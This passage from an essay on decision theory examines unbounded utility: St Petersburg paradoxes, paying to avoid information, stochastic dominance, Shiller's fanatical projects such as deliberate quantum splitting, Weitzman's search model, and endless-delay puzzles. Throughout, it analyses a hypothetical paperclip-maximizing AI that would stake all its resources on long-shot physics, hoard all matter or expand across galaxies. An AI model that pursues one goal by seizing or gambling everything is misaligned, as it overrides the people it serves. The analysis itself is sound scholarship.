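The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game by arguing that anyone who offers it is lying, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The chance of being paid can fall as the prize grows, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. In the example with 4ⁿ paperclips, suppose the promise in hypothesis n has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being kept. Each hypothesis then adds one paperclip to the expected number, which is still infinite. Goodsell also thinks it is too optimistic to infer what the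 universe can contain from what would be convenient for decision theory.

### Two games with the same odds

The agent could try to rank its options using more basic principles that don't require expected values. One of the most appealing is Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which applies when the ways the world might be are divided into a finite number of cases. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some case, it is better overall. Russell and Isaacs call the version that also allows an infinite list of cases the Countable Sure-Thing Principle.

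Goodsell uses two St Petersburg games to show that this version conflicts with unbounded utility. Both games use the same series of coin tosses, but one of them ignores the first toss and starts counting at the second. The table gives the payoffs in units of utility, according to how many tosses after the first it takes to get heads:

| Tosses after the first | Game that ignores the first toss | Full game, first toss heads | Full game, first toss tails | Average of full game |
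|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| n | 2ⁿ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ + 1 |

In every row, the full game is better by one unit on average, so the countable principle implies that it is better overall. But both games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good.

Goodsell resolves the conflict by giving up the countable principle and keeping unbounded utility. He proves that the other standard principles are then consistent, including Savage's finite version, stochastic dominance and the assumption that any two gambles can be compared. So an agent with unbounded utility can rank research against idleness without contradiction, but the proof doesn't establish which should rank higher.

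Russell and Isaacs lean towards keeping the countable principle, which rules out unbounded utility. Paul Christiano published further impossibility results for unbounded utilities in 2022, also based on gambles like the St Petersburg game.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Giving up the countable principle has practical consequences. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money linearly and holds a ticket for A, a St Petersburg game. A stranger is coming to tell her what A will pay. He will then offer her a ticket for B, an identical game that nobody has played yet, in exchange for her ticket and $100. She can pay $50 to avoid the meeting.

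Like the fanatic in the donor's case, Lin will prefer the unplayed game whatever A turns out to pay, so if she meets the stranger, she will hand over the $100 and end up with B. At the moment A and B are equally good to her, so she would rather keep A and be only $50 poorer. She therefore pays the $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met the stranger, refused the swap and kept both her ticket and her money.

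Something similar could happen in research. Suppose an agent has invested in one field of physics, and another field offers an independent gamble of the same kind. Whatever the first field produces, the agent will give something up to exchange that result for the other field's gamble. So it may give something up now to keep the first field's results sealed. The research council avoided evidence because it ignored small probabilities, but this agent avoids it while taking every probability into account. A real agent could hardly learn the full value of a discovery before receiving much of that value, so this example works better as a test of the agent's preferences than as a prediction.

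Fanatics can reply that infinite cases are strange for everyone. Vann McGee's argument, summarised in the forum post *Trust in Bayes*, supports this reply to some extent. The argument constructs a Dutch book against anyone with unbounded utility, meaning a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Russell and Isaacs point out that in puzzles like McGee's the agent has infinitely many strategies, and each is worse than some other. This makes it hard to blame the agent for choosing a bad one.

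Lin doesn't have that excuse. She has only three strategies, and meeting the stranger and keeping her ticket is plainly better than paying to avoid him. Only the number of possible results is infinite, which is normal. Nobody could make a finite list of everything they might see out of a window. An agent with bounded utility can also face infinitely many possible results without ever paying to avoid free information.

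Russell and Isaacs still aren't sure that Lin's kind of preferences are irrational. They describe Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem sensible, but they lead to the same trouble as Lin's. Bounded utility also has the strange consequences described in the donor's case. So the fanatic's reply is a reasonable defence of unbounded utility, but it gives an agent no way to choose between research and idleness.

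### Which repairs bring the incentive back?

Whether the agent has a reason to research exotic physics depends on how it repairs its expected values. Suppose the known universe can supply 10⁵⁶ units of value, and a research project has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of yielding 10⁸⁰. The table gives rough limits on what the agent would sacrifice for the project. Three of the repairs need a scale, which is set here at 10⁵⁶ units:

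| How the agent decides | Most it would give up for the research |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with only this payoff in play | Everything |
| Expected value, with every computable hypothesis | No answer |
| Bounded utility | 2 × 10³⁶ units |
| Lower probabilities for larger payoffs | 10³⁶ units |
| Comparing differences | Everything, if the other hypotheses cancel out |
| Stochastic dominance | Required up to about 10³⁶ units, mostly optional beyond that |

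The three finite figures are close because in each case the agent gives up roughly the probability of success multiplied by the scale. The scale matters more than which of these repairs is used.

**Bounded utility.** De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest repair, because it guarantees that expected values exist. Making utility rise more slowly isn't enough. If utility is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of paperclips, the example with 4ⁿ paperclips has an expected utility of just 4. But the logarithm is still unbounded and computable, so de Blanc's theorem applies once the agent considers every computable hypothesis. Wilkinson discusses a similar repair, in which utility flattens out for very large gains and losses. It works in his model of the future, but he prefers to extend expected value theory instead.

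Russell and Isaacs show that an agent can avoid Lin's problems without a single upper limit on value. It must not have an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, but it may value some things infinitely more than others. For example, it could compare options first by their chance of achieving endless computation, and use a bounded count of paperclips only to break ties. This agent would never sacrifice anything to avoid information. But it would give up any number of paperclips for the slightest increase in the chance of endless computation, which restores the full incentive to research exotic physics.

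**Lower probabilities for larger payoffs.** Suppose the agent divides the probability of any payoff above 10⁵⁶ units by the number of times the payoff exceeds that amount. The probability of 10⁸⁰ units falls from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁴, and the research is worth 10³⁶ units. Raising the payoff to 10²⁰⁰ units wouldn't change this value. All the agent's expected values now exist, but only because some fairly simple hypotheses have probabilities below any computable minimum.

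The agent's beliefs also become very hard to change. If experiments favoured the new physics by 10²⁶ to 1, a learner that gave it a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ would become 99.9999% sure of it. The agent, which began at 10⁻⁴⁴, would still give it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. Even so, it would now stake everything on the research, because 10⁻¹⁸ times 10⁸⁰ is a million times the known budget. With this repair, the agent needs strong evidence before it bets on the research, but it may still bet.

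De Blanc mentions a utility function with much the same effect, in which an agent values a series of observations by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite because only long and therefore improbable hypotheses can provide much of it. However, the function isn't computable, and hardly anyone would want what it measures.

The agent could compare two options case by case and average the differences. A St Petersburg game that pays one extra dollar whatever happens is better than the ordinary game by exactly one dollar, although neither has a finite expected value. Likewise, if research and idleness have the same payoff on every hypothesis except the one about new physics, the other hypotheses cancel out. Research is then 10⁶⁰ units better than idleness, so the agent gives up everything for it.

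If a learner considers every computable hypothesis, the utilities of research and idleness don't cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Research yields enormously more utility under some hypotheses, and idleness yields more under others. By de Blanc's reasoning, these differences grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the expected difference is undefined, just as the two expected values are.

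This repair also conflicts with the idea that games with the same odds are equally good. A third game shows why. It reverses the effect of the full game's first toss, paying 2 if that toss is tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it is heads, so it has the same odds as the two games in the earlier table. But the full game and the third game together always pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2, which is two units more than twice what the other game in the table pays. Two swaps between games with the same odds can therefore produce a certain profit of two units, which would be impossible if each swap were worth nothing. Goodsell prefers to keep the idea that only the odds matter. Wilkinson finds that several proposed extensions of expected value theory can't handle his model of the future, although a stronger one can.

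Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory, since it doesn't require expected values. As in the donor's case, this rule can require an agent to take many gambles with higher expected values if the agent is uncertain enough about the rest of the world.

The figure in the table applies when this uncertainty has the heavy-tailed shape from the donor's case and a width of 10⁵⁶ units, and the total can be negative. The research then dominates if it sacrifices less than about 1.4 × 10³⁶ units. If it sacrifices more than that but less than success would gain, the agent may fund it or not. Tarsney considers this freedom an advantage, because he thinks people can rationally take or turn down a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff.

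The forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* presents Tarsney's result as a challenge to people who avoid speculative research in favour of safer projects. The challenge is fair for moderately long odds, but Tarsney concludes that stochastic dominance no longer requires choosing the speculative option when the odds are long enough.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. He would use stochastic dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. For a learner with unbounded utility that gives every computable hypothesis some probability, expected values always fail, so it would have to use the backup for every decision.

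## A search for ever larger payoffs, and whether it would end

The ideal learner starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express. People and real machines have to think of a hypothesis before they can bet on it, so they could also spend resources looking for new ones. In *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Derek Shiller (2022) argues that a fanatic should fund such a search. "EAs" are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

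He suggests that a fanatic should drop mainstream charities for one of three projects: splitting the universe with quantum events, converting people to whichever religion offers the best chance of a good afterlife, or "absurdist research", which means looking for remote possibilities with even greater payoffs. He leans towards the research because, as far as he knows, nobody is doing it, and most strange possibilities have never occurred to anyone. The search might have only a one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) chance of finding an idea that itself has a one in a quintillion chance of being true. The combined chance would be 10⁻³⁶, but a large enough payoff would still make the search worth all of a fanatic's attention.

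Shiller doesn't want anyone to do this. He thinks the three projects show that fanaticism is unreasonable, even if the arguments that it is rational are correct. He would ignore at least some chances of around one in a trillion.

### Splitting the universe on purpose

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, in separate branches of the universe. Shiller considers a simple version in which each split doubles the number of worlds and so doubles their total value. An agent that set off 1,000 splits in a row would multiply all value by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹.

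His probability of one in a quintillion multiplies three chances of one in a million: that the many-worlds interpretation is true, that this simple version of it is true, and that value really doubles with each split. The expected gain is then about 10²⁸³ times all the value in the world. If the odds against it had 200 more zeros, the expected gain would still be about 10⁸³ times all the value in the world. No fixed probability above zero is low enough to stop the argument, because each further split doubles the expected gain. Sixty splits are enough to make up for odds of one in a quintillion.

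The splits would also require very little. Shiller notes in a footnote that there is even a case against pausing to look for a mistake in the argument. At best, the fanatic loses a few hours by pausing, and at worst, a chance to multiply all the value on Earth many times over. The splits would also double bad things, such as the number of pigs in cramped crates, so a fanatic who thought the world was bad overall would try to prevent the splits.

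One commenter on the post thinks the many-worlds interpretation is probably right but sees no way to use it to make more branches. The commenter argues that the world splits all the time regardless of what people do, and that an experiment only makes some of the branches easier to identify. Constant splitting doesn't by itself rule out making more branches, because a thousand additional splits would turn nature's N worlds into N × 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But the objection works if the agent's splits aren't additional, which is plausible because the particles in its equipment would have gone through quantum events anyway.

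It is also doubtful that anyone can count branches. An even split might produce two worlds, or four with two going each way. A probability of 2/7 could mean two worlds in which the event happens and five in which it doesn't, but quantum events can also have irrational probabilities, which no finite number of equal worlds could match. If there are already infinitely many branches, the agent must compare infinite totals, as the research council must.

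Another objection is that branches have weights, which physicists call measure. When a branch splits, its successors share its weight. After 1,000 even two-way splits there are about 10³⁰¹ branches, each with about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the original weight. If the value of a branch is proportional to its weight, splitting doesn't change the total value.

Carl Shulman, who also commented on the post, gives a strong reason to use weights. Counting all branches equally would make our own observations almost impossible. Suppose a quantum device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flashing each time it runs, and physicists run it 1,000 times. They will probably see about one flash. But if each run produces one branch with a flash and one without, the device flashes around 500 times in most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches. Fewer than 1 in 10²⁸⁸ branches contain five or fewer flashes.

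This rules out equal counting as a way to predict experiments, but it is less conclusive about value. Someone could use weights to predict what they will see and still think that happy people in a branch of tiny weight matter as much as anyone else. No experiment could refute that view. Whether a paperclip maximizer counted branches equally would depend on how its utility function counts paperclips. An agent that did count them equally would have the incentive Shiller describes, if it could find a way to cause more splits.

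### Counting large payoffs on both sides

Shulman's main objection is that Shiller allows for enormous payoffs from a few strange acts but overlooks more likely ways to get them. If baby universes are possible, or hypercomputers (machines that could do calculations no ordinary computer can), a fanatic's best hope of getting them is to help build an advanced and stable civilization. Shulman compares Shiller's argument to a caricature of foreign aid, in which concern for the poor requires people to send all their food to famine regions by FedEx until the senders starve. A plan with an obviously foolish step will do worse than a more sensible plan with the same goal.

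Suppose, for illustration, that a donation raises the chance that an advanced civilization survives by one in a million, and that such a civilization has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a payoff as large as Shiller's. The donation then has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of leading to that payoff, a thousand times the chance that quantum splitting works. If splitting does work, the civilization can also use it, with better theories and far more equipment.

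In reply, Shiller asks whether Shulman knows of a likelier way to gain as much. He grants that a fanatic might want humanity to spread through the stars so that it can pursue more long shots, though he finds this an odd motive. But he doubts that the research should necessarily wait, because people today might have much more influence than people in the future.

Shulman's argument seems stronger where large sums are at stake, because a civilization that survives can still pursue any of the options later. It is weaker against the splitting itself, which costs so little that a fanatic could give nearly everything to protecting civilization and still measure particles. Shulman himself favours bounded utility, with some finite value placed on the easiest ways to pursue infinite payoffs, so he doesn't recommend either course on a fanatic's grounds.

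He also points out that a fanatic who compares branching universes will want the one that branches fastest. If one splits twice as fast as another, the slower one soon becomes negligible in comparison. If an agent chooses among speculative theories by the size of their payoffs, there can therefore always be another theory with a larger payoff, so it is unclear when the agent's search would end.

### What it is worth to find out

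The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares acting now with acting after a free experiment:

value of choosing now = max over acts A of Σ Pr(K) U(A, K)

value of choosing later = Σ Pr(e) × [max over acts A of Σ Pr(K | e) U(A, K)]

K is a way the world might be, e is a possible result of the experiment, and U is utility. The value of the information is the second line minus the first. This value is never negative if the expected utilities are finite, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done without the experiment.

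Suppose an agent could make 10⁵⁶ paperclips for certain, or stake all its resources on a wormhole that has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of existing and would yield 10⁸⁰ paperclips. Without more information, it gambles, because the expected yield is 10⁶⁰ paperclips. With a free and perfect test, it would use the wormhole if it existed and otherwise make its 10⁵⁶ paperclips. The test is therefore worth almost 10⁵⁶ paperclips, since it would nearly always stop the agent from wasting its resources on a wormhole that doesn't exist. An agent that is ready to stake everything on exotic physics also has a strong reason to look for ways to rule it out first.

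Most research uses resources. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the search problem for someone who must pay to open each of several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. The searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, z, which is the sure prize that would make the searcher indifferent to opening the box. If c is the cost of opening it, F is the probability distribution of the prize x, and there is no delay, then z is the solution to

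c = ∫ (x − z) dF(x), from x = z to infinity.

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the prize will exceed z. The best strategy is always to open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop when the best prize found so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

If a box holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, the formula becomes

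z = R − c/p.

A searcher with nothing in hand should open the box only if z is above zero, which means p × R > c. This is the same inequality as in the argument for exotic physics.

The rule favours long shots early in the search. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two processes for making the same product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should try omega first and turn to alpha if omega fails. This order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

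With astronomical prizes, this preference becomes extreme. Suppose box A has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of holding 10⁸⁰ paperclips, box B has a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of holding 10¹⁰⁰, and each costs one paperclip to open. The expected prize is 10⁶⁰ for A and 10¹⁰ for B. But B has the higher reservation price, just under 10¹⁰⁰, so the agent opens it first. The order hardly matters here, because the agent will almost certainly open both.

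The order matters more if research is dangerous. Weitzman notes that his discount factor can also represent the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. If that chance is 1% for each box, the reservation prices fall to about 10⁶² for A and 10¹² for B. The agent should then open A first, because even a small danger is enough to move the wildest ideas down the list.

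### How many failures are enough

An agent may also try the same thing repeatedly. Suppose the prize is 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, each trial costs one paperclip, and the first has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success. Another trial is worth its cost as long as the chance of success is above 10⁻¹⁰⁰. How long that lasts depends on how quickly failures lower the chance:

| Chance of success on the nth trial | Trials before the agent gives up | Chance of ever succeeding |
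|---|---|---|
| Always 10⁻²⁰ | It never gives up | Approaches certainty |
| 10⁻²⁰ / n | 10⁸⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁰ / n² | 10⁴⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Halves after each failure | 266 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The last row resembles the fast law in the earlier model of research spending, where the agent knows how hard the search is. The n² row resembles the slow law, where the agent doesn't know how hard it is.

An agent that stops after 266 trials uses almost none of its resources. The 10⁴⁰ trials would use up paperclips with the mass of five million suns, which is still a tiny part of the reachable universe. But 10⁸⁰ trials would take 10²⁴ times all the known resources, so the agent would run out long before it had a reason to stop. Even if it had enough resources to run them all, its overall chance of success would be only about 90 times what it was after the 266 trials in the last row.

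These figures come from looking one trial ahead, which works when the chance of success never rises. If the first million trials mainly serve to build a better detector, the agent must consider the whole programme. Weitzman's model leaves out research that an agent pays for in stages and can abandon, and it assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a reservation-price rule is still optimal for many ways of learning during the search. Weitzman thinks it is probably better, other things equal, to open a box whose prize is closely correlated with others, because the agent also learns about those. Research in basic physics that bears on many exotic proposals would have that advantage.

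### When a larger prize always remains

The agent stops searching only if it has found a prize higher than every remaining reservation price. Suppose it faces an endless row of boxes. The nth has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of holding 4ⁿ paperclips and costs one paperclip to open, so its reservation price is 4ⁿ − 2ⁿ. These prices rise without limit, so whatever the agent finds, some closed box has a higher reservation price, and the agent never has a reason to stop.

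The agent can't use Weitzman's rule to choose a first box, because no box has the highest reservation price. His proof covers any finite number of boxes, but not an endless row. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later result by Kleinberg and colleagues that limits how well any strategy can do. The limit is the expected value of the largest prize after each prize is capped at its box's reservation price. For the endless row that expected value is infinite, so the result sets no limit.

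The search does end if payoffs grow slowly enough. Suppose the nth box holds 1.9ⁿ paperclips instead, and opening it costs a tenth of a paperclip. The expected prize is then 0.95ⁿ paperclips, which exceeds the cost only for the first 44 boxes. More generally, only finitely many boxes can be worth opening if the expected prizes of all the boxes add up to a finite total and each box costs at least some fixed positive amount.

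Absurdist research looks more like the first row of boxes. Someone who takes 1,000 deliberate splits seriously has little reason to think a million splits are much less plausible, yet the payoff rises from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### The wine that always improves

An agent can fail to produce anything even when its research keeps succeeding. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves forever, and asked when its owner should drink it. Whatever day the owner chooses, the next day would be better, but an owner who always waits for a better day never drinks the wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle.

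Suppose that each century of research doubles the number of paperclips an agent could eventually make. Starting production after ten centuries is then better than starting after nine, and starting after eleven is better still, but an agent that waits forever makes none.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who faces a similar trap. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, but each evening, before he can go to Heaven, God offers him two more days there for another day in Hell. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

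Even an agent that considers its later choices has no stable plan, because every plan it might predict for itself gives it a reason to do something else. If it expects to stop researching at some later date, it does better to keep researching until then. If it expects never to stop, it should start making paperclips now. But it will face the same choice next century, when the same reasoning would lead it to stop, and that gives it a reason to keep researching now.

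The agent can escape if it can bind itself, for example by building a factory that will start on a fixed date and that it can't switch off. But it still has no best date to choose. Arntzenius and colleagues think that when every option is worse than some other, we can rank the options but can't say which one the agent should choose. If utility has a ceiling, they suggest picking a very large number, since that gets close to the ceiling. That advice doesn't work with unbounded utility, because there is no ceiling to get close to.

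They argue that failing to escape needn't be irrational. In another puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many she has to leave Eden. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. They conclude that if her choice about one piece has no effect on her later choices, she should take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. They attribute her expulsion to her inability to bind herself to a plan.

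This defence relies on the principle that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle and shows that it would have surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents in such cases can be exploited for money even though their preferences have no obvious defect. On either view, an unbounded maximizer should arrange a way to commit itself before it begins, because it can't rely on later wanting to stop.

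### What waiting costs

Unlike the owner of the wine, an agent in the real universe loses something by waiting. On Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies pass out of reach each year. An agent that hasn't begun to expand therefore loses about one part in seven billion of its budget annually, or roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁶ paperclips. It loses much less to burning stars, since the Sun turns only about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year.

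An unbounded maximizer would often accept these losses. With a prize of 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, another year of research is worth the delay if the chance of finding the prize that year is more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁵⁴. Suppose the chance is 10⁻²⁰ in the first year and halves after each year of failure. The agent would then give up after 113 years. If each trial used up only one paperclip instead of a year, it would give up after 266 trials. If the chance in year n is instead 10⁻²⁰/n, the agent would continue for about 7 × 10³³ years, long after losing nearly all the galaxies it could have used.

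It can avoid most of the loss by expanding while it does the research. Spacecraft can reach distant galaxies and begin gathering their matter before anyone has decided what to do with it. The loss from delay is therefore a strong reason to expand early, but only a weak reason to start making paperclips early.

While the agent waits, something could also destroy it or its resources. Suppose each century of research doubles the possible number of paperclips but has a 1% chance of losing everything. Another century then multiplies the expected number by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, so the unbounded agent always prefers to wait. Its chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 4 in 100,000, and if it never stops, it is certain to lose everything eventually.

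The bounded paperclip agent, with utility n / (n + k), would stop once it could make 49 times k paperclips. It would then have 98% of its maximum utility, and another doubling wouldn't be worth the 1% risk. But the bound makes it stop only because waiting has risks or other drawbacks. Without them, this agent would also gain a little from every delay.

### Endless research on a small budget

Research can continue forever without taking the whole budget. If an agent spends 1% of its resources on research in the first century and halves that share every century after, it can keep going forever and never spend more than 2% in total. An experiment that needs every galaxy would take the whole budget even if it lasted only a day. How to split resources between research and production at any one time depends on how much the chance of success would rise with more research, and that increase can be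 very small even when the research is worth continuing forever.

The search for new ideas may need especially few resources, because much of it is thinking, and extra galaxies may not speed up thinking much when each step depends on the last. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, proposes treating decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target, instead of a search for the best plan. An agent that worked this way could act on a good plan while it looked for a better one. Weitzman likewise notes that if a project yields benefits during the search, it may be best to start with it, even though something better will probably replace it.

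An agent with unbounded utility might still hold back everything it owns, depending on what the discovery would do. If the discovery would produce an enormous lump sum from a small seed, as in the proposals for making baby universes from a few kilograms of matter, the agent can keep the seed and the laboratory and turn the rest into paperclips. But if the discovery has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of happening and would multiply the number of paperclips from each remaining kilogram by 10³⁰, each kilogram in reserve is worth, on average, ten billion times as much as a kilogram used now. Unless the agent could recycle finished paperclips, it would then keep all its matter in reserve, even if the research needed only one small laboratory.
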